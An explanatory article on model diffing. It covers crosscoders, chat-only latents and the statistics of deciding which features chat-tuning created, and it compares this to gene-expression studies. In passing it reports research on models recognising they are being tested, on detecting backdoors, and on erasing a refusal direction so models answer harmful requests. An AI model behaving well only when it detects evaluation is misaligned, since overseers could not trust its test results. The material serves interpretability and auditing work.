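# Deciding which internal features chat-tuning created or removed: the statistics of model diffing

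## How researchers compare a base model with its chat-tuned version

Model diffing is the study of how further training changes a language model's internal representations. Developers usually build a chat assistant in two stages. They first pretrain a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it is given. They then train the same network further to follow instructions and hold a dialogue, which produces the chat model. The two models have the same architecture and similar weights, so a researcher can give both the same sentence and compare their internal representations.

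Chat-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, so Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect its effects to be limited in scope and perhaps easier to understand than a whole model. Comparing the base and chat-tuned models usually produces a list of internal features that seem to exist in only one of them. These lists are hard to trust. On one small model, the same researchers found that most entries from the original crosscoder method were artefacts. Deciding which entries to believe is largely a statistical problem. Biologists faced a version of this problem more than twenty years ago, when they began to compare the activity of thousands of genes between two groups of samples.

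### Activations and dictionaries

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, carries a long vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back. The vector at any layer is therefore the token's initial encoding plus all the updates so far, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The value of the vector at a given layer and token is called an activation. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google often used in this literature, has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers. Researchers often take its activations at layer 13, halfway through the network.

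The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because each one often responds to several unrelated things. Most work on model diffing instead assumes that a feature, such as French text or a request for something harmful, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Under this assumption, an activation is roughly a sum of a few such directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

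There can be many more directions than dimensions. A space of 2,304 dimensions can contain at most 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, so if the model represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that reading off one feature also picks up any overlapping feature active on the same input. This interference stays small if features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs.

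Superposition means storing more features than there are numbers to hold them. In the smallest example, two features share one number, with the first stored as positive values and the second as negative values. As long as the two rarely occur together, keeping only the positive part recovers the first feature, and keeping only the negative part recovers the second. As the features become rarer, the share of variance that these rules miss goes to zero, whereas any purely linear readout misses at least half. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues point out that the methods built on it can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

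The standard tool for pulling the directions apart is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on a model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of non-negative numbers $f_1, f_2, \dots$, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ and adds up the results, plus a constant:

$$\hat{h} = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b}$$

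Training minimises the error of this reconstruction plus a charge for activity:

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|$$

The penalty makes the description sparse. It includes the length of each direction because otherwise training could make every $f_j$ tiny and every direction long, which would lower the penalty without reducing the number of active latents.

A latent is a direction together with a rule for when it is active, and the full set of latents is called the dictionary. Researchers make the dictionary several times, or even hundreds of times, larger than the number of dimensions so that each feature can have its own direction. They work out what a latent stands for by reading the passages on which it is most active, or by having a language model read them and write a label. A latent is a guess at a feature of the model, and it may be a poor one.

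### The crosscoder

Training a separate autoencoder on each model would give two dictionaries with no link between them. Researchers would then have to match the latents in one to those in the other, which is awkward because autoencoder training is partly random. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) proposed the crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary for both models at once.

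It works as follows. Both models read the same text, and at each token the researcher records a pair of activations, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$, from the same layer. An encoder reads the pair and computes one activation for each latent:

$$f_j = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}} + \mathbf{w}_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. There is only one $f_j$, and it serves both models. The decoders are separate, so each latent has two directions:

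$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{base}} \qquad\qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}}$$

Training minimises both reconstruction errors together with the sparsity charge, which now counts both directions:

$$\|h^{\text{base}}-\hat{h}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}}-\hat{h}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

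Because the activation is shared, researchers don't need to match latents between the two models. Latent 500 is active on the same tokens in both models by construction, and only its two directions can differ. If a latent helps reconstruct the chat activations but not the base activations, any length in its base direction increases the penalty without reducing the error, so training pushes that length towards zero.

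The charge adds the two lengths separately, and this choice matters. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up from the same group at Anthropic, note that it encourages latents that belong to one model only. Treating the two directions as one long vector and charging for its length does not produce such latents. (The same pressure can also erase a base direction that is short but real.)

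BatchTopK is a second way to enforce sparsity. Instead of applying a penalty, it scales each latent activation by the lengths of the decoder directions, keeps the $nk$ largest in a batch of $n$ inputs, and sets the rest to zero. Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the Gemma 2 2B pair, using a mixture of web text and chat data, and tuned them so that about 100 latents were active at a time. Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, two chat models from different companies, on 100 million pairs of activations aligned token by token.

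### The relative norm difference

Once the crosscoder is trained, the comparison of the two models comes down to comparing lengths. Write $C_j$ for the length of latent $j$'s chat direction and $B_j$ for the length of its base direction. The relative norm difference is then

$$\Delta_j = \tfrac12\left(1 + \frac{C_j - B_j}{\max(C_j, B_j)}\right)$$

The score runs from 0, where the latent has no chat direction, to 1, where it has no base direction. A latent whose two directions are equally long scores 0.5. Minder and colleagues label a latent base-only if it scores between 0 and 0.1, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only between 0.9 and 1.

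Suppose a latent's chat direction has length 1.5 and its base direction has length 0.12. Dividing the difference, 1.38, by the larger length gives 0.92. Adding 1 and halving the result gives a score of 0.96, so the latent counts as chat-only. If the base direction had length 1.35, the latent would score 0.55 and count as shared. If it had length 0.6, the latent would score 0.8 and get no label.

When the chat direction is longer, the formula simplifies to one minus half the ratio of base length to chat length. A score of 0.9 means the base direction is one fifth as long as the chat direction, so the label "chat-only" is slightly loose. The cut-off is a convention, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use 0.95, which allows the base direction one tenth of the chat length. The score depends only on the lengths, so a latent whose two directions are equally long but point in opposite ways scores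 exactly 0.5 and counts as shared.

### The first comparison, and how its authors read it

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. Their crosscoder had one million latents. When they plotted the relative lengths, the latents fell into three clear groups. One very large group was shared by both models, and each model also had its own group of between four and five thousand latents. They took the two small groups to be features that the model had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning. If the crosscoder reconstructs the base model's activations without using a latent, then the base model presumably lacks that concept, and fine-tuning must have added it.

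The researchers presented this work as preliminary and acknowledged that they had picked the interpretable examples by hand and that most of the latents exclusive to one model were not immediately interpretable. A shared latent's directions in the two models nearly always lined up. For a few thousand shared latents, though, the correlation was very low or negative, and the researchers suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way.

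The examples that Minder and colleagues later published for Gemma show why the approach attracted people. One chat-only latent responds to questions about personal experiences and feelings, especially the model's own. Its activation reaches 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?". Another reaches 48 on a message expressing dislike of French people and stays at zero on a question about building a bomb, so it seems to track stereotyping rather than harm in general. Both latents come from the BatchTopK crosscoder. These examples are good evidence of what the latents respond to but much weaker evidence about the base model, since a latent can have a clear meaning in chat transcripts and still correspond to something the base model already represented.

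Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many fired in seemingly unrelated contexts. The base model and the fine-tuned model had almost the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones on the two sides resembled each other, with latents about chatbot behaviour in both groups. These patterns fit poorly with the simple reading that an exclusive latent marks a concept only one model has, since one would then expect the two groups to look less alike.

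### Other ways to build the list

The most obvious alternative is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on one model, usually the base model, apply it unchanged to the activations of both, and find which latents are more active in one model than in the other on the same text. Lindsey and colleagues already described this option. It depends on the autoencoder still reconstructing the second model's activations well, which earlier work had found to be largely true. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses this method to compare a clean model with a copy carrying a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. It runs both models on identical prompts containing the trigger and treats the latents with the largest shifts in activation as candidates for the backdoor. Because the autoencoder is fixed in advance, this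 method is good at showing how the second model uses the first model's features. However, a direction that is new in the second model has no latent of its own and can appear only as a blend of existing latents or as reconstruction error.

Researchers can also train an autoencoder on only the difference between the two models' activations. In a two-week research sprint, Jacob and Santiago ran Gemma 2 2B and its chat version on the same text, took the difference between their activations at layer 13, and trained a BatchTopK autoencoder with 18,000 latents on the results. They were partly motivated by the resemblance between the two groups of exclusive latents in crosscoders. Anything both models represent identically cancels in the subtraction, so the whole dictionary can be used to describe what changed. One latent they found was connected with role-play, and subtracting its direction from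 the chat model's activations removed the role-play from the model's answers. However, the difference doesn't show what the base model represented, so a large difference along some direction might come from a feature that is new in the chat model or from an old one that the chat model represents more strongly.

A survey by Barez and colleagues describes a more laborious method that tries to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the text. The researcher starts with a dictionary for the base model and trains it further in stages, first on the base model run on the fine-tuning data, then on the fine-tuned model run on the original data, and finally on the fine-tuned model run on the fine-tuning data. Only features exclusive to the final stage are likely to have come from fine-tuning.

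Each of these procedures defines a difference between the models in its own way. A feature can appear as a chat-only latent in a crosscoder, look unremarkable under a base-model dictionary, and be split over several latents in a dictionary of differences, even when all three computations are correct. Interpreting a list of changed features therefore requires knowing which procedure produced it.

### Why auditors want such lists

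Comparing two versions of a model borrows an idea from software engineering, where programmers usually review only the lines that an update changed. Lindsey and colleagues trace the hope of reviewing neural networks in the same way to a team at OpenAI in 2018. If an earlier version of a model has passed its safety checks, an auditor could concentrate on what training has added since. A list of changed features might also point to problems that behavioural tests miss because nobody thought to test for them. Jacob and Santiago give the example of an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that was meant to improve the model's personality but unexpectedly made it much more sycophantic.

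The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's 2025 safety report on that model, describes a comparison between two stages of fine-tuning, without the base model. Anthropic trained one sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a post-training snapshot, checked that it transferred to other snapshots, and ranked its latents by how much their average activation rose between an early post-training snapshot and the final model. On artificial scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, the top-ranked latent was labelled "Fake or suspicious content". Latents for fictional content and machine-generated text also rose on tests of this kind. Together with other evidence, this led Anthropic to conclude that the model had become better at recognising internally that it was being tested. This matters to auditors because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave less well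 elsewhere.

The lists vary in how informative they are. "Word fragments and partial tokens" ranked third on those same scenarios, and on ordinary chat questions the large changes mostly concerned the formatting of the conversation, such as the colon after the word "Human". The company was somewhat reassured that no latents related to deception or secrecy appeared among those that changed, although it added that the experiments were far from conclusive. Auditors therefore use these lists to see both what changed and what didn't. A false entry leads someone to investigate a change that never happened, while a missing entry can help a model pass its review.

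### How biologists find genes that differ

Every cell in a body carries nearly the same genes, but cells differ in how active each gene is. RNA sequencing measures this activity, called expression, by counting the molecules that cells copy from each gene. In a typical experiment, a biologist samples two groups, such as treated and untreated patients, and measures thousands or tens of thousands of genes in every sample. *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Genomics* (Gupta, 2025) says three to six samples per group is common, since each one costs money. Finding the genes whose activity differs between the groups is called differential expression.

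Gerard and Stephens (2017), in *Empirical Bayes Shrinkage and False Discovery Rate Estimation, Allowing For Unwanted Variation*, summarise the usual first step, which is to compute two numbers for each gene $j$. These are an estimate $\hat\beta_j$ of the difference between the groups and a standard error $\hat{s}_j$, which measures how much that estimate would typically vary if someone repeated the experiment with new samples. Suppose a gene averages 8.0 in five treated samples and 7.0 in five untreated ones, on a scale where one unit means a doubling. If samples within a group typically differ from their average by 0.5, the standard error is about 0.32, and the estimated difference of 1.0 is roughly three times as large. If they typically differ by 2.0, the standard error is about 1.26, and the same difference could easily be chance.

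The biologist then converts each pair $(\hat\beta_j, \hat{s}_j)$ into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the gene did not differ at all. The biologist ranks the genes by p-value and chooses a cutoff, usually to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among the selected genes. The selected genes are the result of the experiment, and the most promising go on to further laboratory tests.

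A crosscoder comparison has much the same outline. It too examines thousands of candidates, expects most of them to be alike in the two conditions, and ends with a list of those that are not. The parts line up like this:

| Differential expression | Model diffing |
|---|---|
| gene | latent |
| condition (treated or untreated) | model (chat or base) |
| sample (one patient, animal or cell culture) | ? |

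The last row is the difficult one. In the biologist's experiment, the standard error comes from the spread between samples within a group. A crosscoder comparison of Gemma 2 2B has one base model, one chat model and one score per latent, with no standard error. Tokens, prompts, training runs of the dictionary or training runs of the chat model could each be treated as the samples, and these choices would give very different standard errors.

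## What it means for a feature to be created, removed or only changed

Whatever researchers treat as samples, they need to define the quantity they are estimating before they can give it a standard error, and the phrase "specific to the chat model" doesn't define one. It can refer to at least six different claims, some that chat-tuning created something new and others that it only changed how the model uses something it already had. A different observation would refute each claim.

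### Six claims behind one phrase

Taken literally, it makes little sense to say that a direction does not exist in the base model. The two models' residual streams have the same size, so any direction in one is also a direction in the other. What the base model can lack is a use for it. Earlier layers use a direction by adding some amount of it to the activation whenever the input has a certain property. Later layers use it by computing something different when that amount changes. For a model $M$ and an input $x$, a feature therefore contributes

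$$a_M(x)\,\mathbf{u}_M$$

to the activation, where $\mathbf{u}_M$ is a direction of length 1 and $a_M(x)$ is the amount. Fine-tuning can alter the amount, the direction or the response of the later layers.

Suppose the chat model has a feature in this full sense. The table gives a short name to each claim someone might make about the base model.

| Claim | What it says about the base model | What would refute it |
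|---|---|---|
| Absent | No layer produces the feature or responds to it | A base direction that tracks the same property |
| Dormant | Later layers would respond to the direction, but no input makes it active | One ordinary input on which it is active |
| Weaker | The same inputs activate the same direction, but less strongly | Equal strength in both models |
| Relocated | Different inputs activate the same direction | The same inputs activate it most strongly in both models |
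| Rotated | The same inputs activate a different direction | Nearly parallel directions in the two models |
| Inert | The same inputs activate the same direction, but the output does not depend on it | A change in the base model's output when someone adds or erases the direction |

The claims can overlap, since a feature can rotate and weaken at the same time. Some are also harder to establish than others. One good example can refute the claim that a feature is absent from the base model, but no amount of text can prove it, because the model might represent the property on inputs nobody tried or in a form nobody looked for.

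Chat-tuning created a feature in the full sense only if the feature was absent from the base model. If the feature was dormant, chat-tuning supplied the trigger. In the other four cases, it adjusted something the base model already had.

### What the chat-only label leaves open

The relative norm difference compares two lengths, so it can't distinguish most of these claims. Crosscoder training doesn't use the models' outputs, so an inert feature looks like any other shared one. Because the models share each latent's activation, the crosscoder must split a relocated feature among several latents, one of which may well appear chat-only. Minder and colleagues acknowledge a significant limitation: the crosscoder architecture gives them no way to distinguish latents that chat-tuning created from existing ones whose activation patterns merely shifted.

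Rotation should be easier to see, because a latent can have a different direction in each model. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the original type of crosscoder, which uses a sparsity penalty, 90% of the shared latents have a cosine above 0.9 between their two directions, meaning an angle of less than about 26 degrees. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 61% do. The remaining shared latents are candidates for rotation, and there are roughly 5,400 of them in the first dictionary and 24,000 in the second. Both dictionaries describe the same layer of the same two models, so at least one of these figures must reflect the dictionary more than it reflects chat-tuning.

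A rotated feature can also look like a new one. The sparsity penalty is the same for one latent with two directions as for two latents with one direction each, so training may split the feature into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. The chat-only latent then has a direction that the base activations don't contain, so a search for it there will find little. Barez and colleagues conclude that dictionary methods cannot yet separate features that fine-tuning introduced from features that the tuned model only represents differently. They recommend treating supposedly exclusive features as hypotheses.

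### Pairs of nearly parallel latents

Minder and colleagues found some direct evidence of relocation in their original-type crosscoder, which had 3,176 chat-only and 1,437 base-only latents. They compared the chat direction of every chat-only latent with the base direction of every base-only latent, and 109 of the roughly 4.6 million pairs had a cosine above 0.9. Chance can't explain this, because the closest of that many pairs of random directions in 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.11.

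They then checked whether the two latents in each pair were active on the same text. They counted a latent as strongly active on a token if its activation exceeded 70% of the pair's maximum. Their divergence score is the share of such tokens on which the other latent stayed below 30% of that maximum. If 100 tokens strongly activate at least one of the two latents, and the other stays below 30% on 80 of them, the score is 0.8. About 60% of the pairs were active mainly in different contexts. Some pairs scored close to 1, while others overlapped substantially.

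The overlapping pairs are probably cases where the crosscoder stored one shared concept twice, an artefact called Latent Decoupling. The pairs with scores near 1 are harder to classify. Both models seem to use the same direction but on different inputs, so the label "chat-only" is accurate only for the inputs. Chat-tuning created a feature here if we identify features by the inputs that activate them, but not if we identify them by direction. Later layers receive only the direction, which is a reason to go by direction, although fine-tuning may have changed those layers too.

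The 109 pairs involve only about 3% of the chat-only latents, but the search would miss any relocated feature whose base half ended up in a shared latent or was spread over several latents. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, Minder and colleagues widened the search to every latent with a score below 0.6 and found no such pairs.

### Refusal before chat-tuning

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a single direction that controls refusal in each of 13 chat models. When they erased it from the activations, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. They also found that base models already express this direction, which suggests that safety training repurposes it rather than creating it.

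Kissane and colleagues (2024) measured refusal behaviour directly in *Base LLMs refuse too*. Base models refused 48% of harmful requests and chat models refused 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless ones. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, a direction taken from the chat model could both cause and prevent refusals in the base model. For those two models, this rules out "absent", "dormant" and "inert". It doesn't distinguish "weaker" from "relocated", because a lower refusal rate could mean that the direction is less active on every harmful request or fully active on only some of them.

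Kissane and colleagues did not find the same simple reinforcement of an existing mechanism in LLaMA 1 7B, an older model. Its training data was collected before the release of ChatGPT, so it cannot have picked up refusals from ChatGPT's published answers. In the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*, one of the researchers added that Pythia 12B, another early base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt used a plain user-and-assistant format. It refused all of them when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, although many of these refusals were clumsy.

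Whether chat-tuning created refusal therefore depends partly on what was in the pretraining data. More recent data may include chatbot transcripts, and some developers add refusals on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a pretraining dataset called RefuseWeb, made by turning harmful web pages into dialogues that teach the model to decline harmful requests. A base model trained on it would already have much of the refusal behavior normally attributed to chat-tuning.

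Refusal may not be a single feature. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies several distinct directions that produce refusals in different styles. A base model could have some of these directions but not others, so evidence about refusal in general doesn't establish whether chat-tuning created or only changed the feature that a particular crosscoder latent represents.

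### Chat directions that work in the base model

The refusal experiments applied a direction from the tuned model to the base model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) calls this backward transfer. In forward transfer, a direction from the base model controls the tuned model.

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) used backward transfer to test what their method found. Their crosscoder reserves most of its dictionary for latents that the two models don't share, and its training objective includes an extra term for reconstructing the difference between the models' activations. They applied it to ten model organisms, which are models that researchers fine-tune to have a known property. Most started as chat models, so "base" here means the model before this narrow tuning.

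Adding the recovered directions to the untuned model often produced the tuned behaviour. For example, one organism had learned from synthetic documents that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The untuned model correctly rejected this claim but endorsed it once the researchers added the direction. Directions from models tuned on bad advice likewise made the untuned model give harmful answers. Kassem and colleagues interpret the harmful-advice direction as a capability that was present in the untuned model but normally inactive, which is the claim labelled "dormant" in the table.

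The baking example shows why that interpretation needs care. The documents were written to implant the false 450°F claim, so it would be odd to say that the untuned model already contained the belief in dormant form. But it did already represent cakes, ovens, heat and the number 450, and the passages that most activate the latent are full of these words. Adding a blend of old features could be enough to make the model produce a new claim. Successful backward transfer therefore shows that the base model's later layers respond to a direction, but not that its earlier layers ever produce it or that it has the same meaning in both models.

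In one model organism, the latent's meaning visibly differed between the tuned and untuned models. The tuned model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences that seemed unrelated to animals. When Kassem and colleagues added its latent to the untuned model, that model talked more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, without clearly preferring cats. So the direction also affected the untuned model, but apparently had a much broader meaning there.

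### The case that tuning reuses old features

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, argue that fine-tuning recombines existing features instead of learning new ones. They trained sparse autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths in each, and applied them unchanged to the chat versions. The share of variance that the autoencoders missed rose by about 5% when the input switched from web text to chat text, and by only another 2–3% when the model switched from base to chat. Both increases were very small for Qwen, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in its pretraining data. Autoencoders trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones.

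Good transfer might only mean that the two models' activations are almost identical. To check this, Galichin and colleagues examined the tokens where the activations clearly diverged, with a cosine below 0.9, which made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. On these tokens, the autoencoder's squared error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations, so the old dictionary captured part of what had changed. But the two models activated quite different sets of latents, with an overlap of 0.1 to 0.5, where 1 would mean identical sets. The researchers call this feature drift, and most of it would count as relocation in the table's terms.

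*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found a similar contrast in Gemma 3 1B. After training on a language inference task, activations at a late layer still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with their original values, but for the latent activations computed from them the similarity had fallen to 0.56. The model had already been instruction-tuned, so this result doesn't cover the step from base to chat.

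Low overlap between latents can overstate how much the model's representations have changed. An autoencoder sets weakly active latents to zero, so a small change in the activation can switch many of them on or off even if the model represents much the same things as before. The right baseline is the overlap after a random change of the same size to the activation.

An experiment on refusal in Gemma 2 2B adds causal evidence. Galichin and colleagues took the 64 latents from the base dictionary that, in the chat model, responded most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, and combined their directions to approximate the refusal direction. Erasing this combination from the chat model's activations reduced its safety score from 1.0 to about 0.1, as much as erasing the refusal direction itself. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless prompts. When they chose 64 latents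 in the same way from the base model's activations, only 5 were the same, and these latents controlled the chat model poorly.

However, the better combination had a cosine of only 0.51 with the refusal direction. Squaring that gives 0.26, so about three quarters of the direction's squared length lies outside the chosen latents. Old features are enough to control refusal, but the experiment does not show what the rest of the direction is. Galichin and colleagues also describe refusal as absent in base models, which is hard to reconcile with the 48% that Kissane and colleagues measured.

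### The case for new structure

The evidence for new structure is weaker. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small update alongside them, and then trained autoencoders on the difference between the adapted and original activations. Prasanth K compared each learned direction with all 16,384 directions in a public dictionary for the base model, and the best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.071. The paper gives a value of roughly zero for random directions and concludes that the update occupies a largely separate set of directions.

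The expected similarity between two random directions is zero, but the best of 16,384 random matches would average about 0.067 in 3,584 dimensions, the size of this model's residual stream. The learned directions therefore match the base dictionary hardly better than random directions would. They could be new, or many latents could have barely moved from their random starting points during training. Comparing two dictionaries trained separately on the base model would show how much mismatch is normal, and Prasanth K lists the lack of this comparison as a limitation. Other limitations are the use of a single random seed and the fact that the adapted models gave the same outputs as the original on test prompts, which leaves no change in behaviour for the new directions to explain.

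The paper also reports that the base dictionary cannot reconstruct the differences, with errors larger than the differences. But this dictionary was trained to reconstruct whole activations. If fine-tuning weakens an old feature, the difference contains a negative amount of it, and latents that can't go below zero can't represent that. A fairer test would reconstruct the two activations separately and then subtract one reconstruction from the other.

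Both cases rely mostly on averages, which can't settle whether a particular latent is new. Only 134 of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 73,728 latents were labelled chat-only. Even if chat-tuning had created all of these, an old dictionary might still reconstruct the chat activations nearly as well as before. A combination of old latents can also approximate a new direction, so good reconstruction doesn't prove reuse. On balance, the evidence suggests that chat-tuning mostly reuses existing features. It could also have created a few new ones, and these may be the features an auditor is looking for.

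### When a feature seems to disappear

Each claim in the table has a counterpart for features that the base model has and the chat model seems to lack. Researchers have studied these much less. Minder and colleagues concentrated on chat-only latents and say that they left the base-only ones relatively unexplored. The counts also depend heavily on the method. For the Gemma pair, the original type of crosscoder produced 1,437 base-only latents and the BatchTopK version produced 5, a far steeper drop than the one in chat-only latents, from 3,176 to 134. Shi and colleagues warn that an apparent difference between models can come partly from training the dictionary, and the almost three-hundredfold drop in base-only latents when the training method changed is a good reason to take the warning seriously.

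Even when a feature really stops being active, training may have only suppressed it, so that ordinary inputs no longer activate it but the weights can still produce it. Most of the evidence on this comes from work on unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget particular knowledge. If that knowledge returns more easily than a model could learn it from scratch, the training had only suppressed it.

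The strictest version of this test does not change the model's weights. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) changes the prompt to emphasise key words linked to the supposedly forgotten knowledge, and always takes the model's most likely next token. This recovered about twice as much "unlearned" knowledge as sampling from the model's predictions. Because the test involved no retraining, the model must still have contained the knowledge.

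Other tests allow a little retraining. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retrains models on paragraphs that discuss a forgotten concept but leave out the answers to the test questions. After unlearning with two methods in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, accuracy across 18 concepts had finished recovering by the second pass through the paragraphs. The retraining text may not even need to be about the same subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), forgotten facts came back after training on text in the same format about different entities, but not after training on text about the same entities in a different format. Unlearning may have mainly suppressed a way of answering and left the facts largely in place.

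*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines this kind of recovery in networks whose concepts are logical clauses. Training on unrelated clauses could bring back an erased one, and as it did, the weights moved almost entirely in the reverse direction of the original erasure.

With enough training, suppression can turn into removal, so whether a rule counts as removed can depend on when the network is tested. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studies networks that learn an artificial grammar and are then fine-tuned to delete some of its rules. The networks soon stopped using the deleted rules. At first they could relearn most of them much faster than a new network could learn them, but this advantage disappeared after longer fine-tuning. The exception was the lowest level of the grammar, which a new network learned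 within a few steps and the fine-tuned networks always took longer to relearn.

Chat-tuning is short compared with pretraining and usually does not aim to erase anything, so a base-only latent seems more likely to have been suppressed than erased. This is still a guess, because the unlearning studies mostly measured answers, not latents. A more direct test would be to briefly retrain the chat model on ordinary web text and check whether the latent's base direction becomes active again sooner than it would in a model that never had it.

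## How the training of a crosscoder produces false chat-only latents

When Minder and colleagues replaced the sparsity penalty with BatchTopK, the number of chat-only latents fell from 3,176 to 134. Either the penalty had been producing false chat-only latents, or BatchTopK was missing thousands of real ones. The mathematics of the loss suggests that the penalty was mainly responsible. It can shrink a latent's base-model direction to zero even when the base model uses that direction, which Minder and colleagues call Complete Shrinkage. It can also let training store one concept shared by both models as two separate latents, which they call Latent Decoupling.

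### Complete Shrinkage

One concept and one latent are enough to show the effect. Suppose the latent's activation is 1 whenever the concept is present, and the concept adds 1.0 to the chat model's activation along some direction but only 0.3 to the base model's. An accurate crosscoder would give the latent a chat direction of length 1.0 and a base direction of length 0.3. Training instead looks for the lengths $C$ and $B$ that minimise the squared errors plus the penalty, which in this example is 0.35 per unit of length:

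$$\tfrac12(1.0 - C)^2 + \tfrac12(0.3 - B)^2 + 0.35\,(C + B)$$

The halves only make the arithmetic tidier. Without them, a penalty of 0.7 would give the same answer.

No term in the loss contains both lengths, so each can be minimized separately. The slope of the loss in $C$ is $C - 0.65$, so the best $C$ is 0.65. The slope in $B$ is $B + 0.05$, which is positive for every possible length, so the best $B$ is 0. Keeping the accurate base length of 0.3 would add 0.105 to the loss in penalty, while setting it to 0 adds only 0.045 in error.

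A true strength of $s$ becomes $s - 0.35$, or zero if $s$ is smaller than 0.35. The relative norm difference therefore rises from 0.85, where the latent gets no label, to 1, the maximum. The label can be wrong even if the base direction doesn't vanish. With a base strength of 0.48, the two lengths would be 0.65 and 0.13, and the latent would just reach the cut-off of 0.9. In this example, the chat-only label covers any concept that the base model represents at up to nearly half the chat strength, although the cut-off is meant to allow only one fifth.

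More training text does not help, because the penalty removes the same amount however much evidence there is for the base direction. A stronger concept, with strengths of 10 and 3, would be distorted less: the lengths would be 9.65 and 2.65, and the score would move only from 0.85 to 0.86. When a latent's activation varies from token to token, the amount removed is 0.35 times the average activation divided by the average squared activation, so latents that are usually only weakly active lose the most. The 0.35 is illustrative; Minder and colleagues used a penalty of about 0.04, and the damage it does depends on the scale of the activations.

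### Latent Decoupling

Now suppose both models represent a concept equally strongly, along directions of length 1, and that it is active by an amount $\alpha$. A single shared latent incurs a penalty proportional to

$$\alpha\,(1 + 1) = 2\alpha$$

The crosscoder could also store the concept as twins, one latent with only a base direction and one with only a chat direction, both active by $\alpha$:

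$$\alpha\,(1 + 0) + \alpha\,(0 + 1) = 2\alpha$$

The reconstructions are identical too, so the total loss is the same. But the results would wrongly show the twins as one base-only latent and one chat-only latent.

One shared latent and a pair of twins incur the same loss because the loss adds the two lengths separately. Lindsey and colleagues designed it this way so that they could compare it with the loss of separately trained autoencoders. They mainly studied several layers of one model, and they note that the loss in effect measures how many latent-layer pairs are active. When a crosscoder compares two models instead of layers, a shared latent forms two latent-model pairs, and the twins together also form two. Given enough latents, a crosscoder could split every shared concept this way and become two unconnected autoencoders without increasing its loss.

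If the two models use a concept on exactly the same inputs, twins at least waste a place in the dictionary, which counts against them. The balance changes when the inputs only overlap. Suppose the concept is active on 100 tokens: on 60 of them in both models, on 25 only in the chat model and on 15 only in the base model. The ideal dictionary would have a separate latent for each of these three groups. The alternative is one chat-only latent for all 85 chat tokens and one base-only latent for all 75 base tokens. With all strengths and lengths equal to 1, the two solutions compare as follows:

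| Solution | Latents needed | Summed activation × length | Active latents, summed over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, chat-only and base-only | 3 | 160 | 100 |
| Chat-only and base-only | 2 | 160 | 160 |

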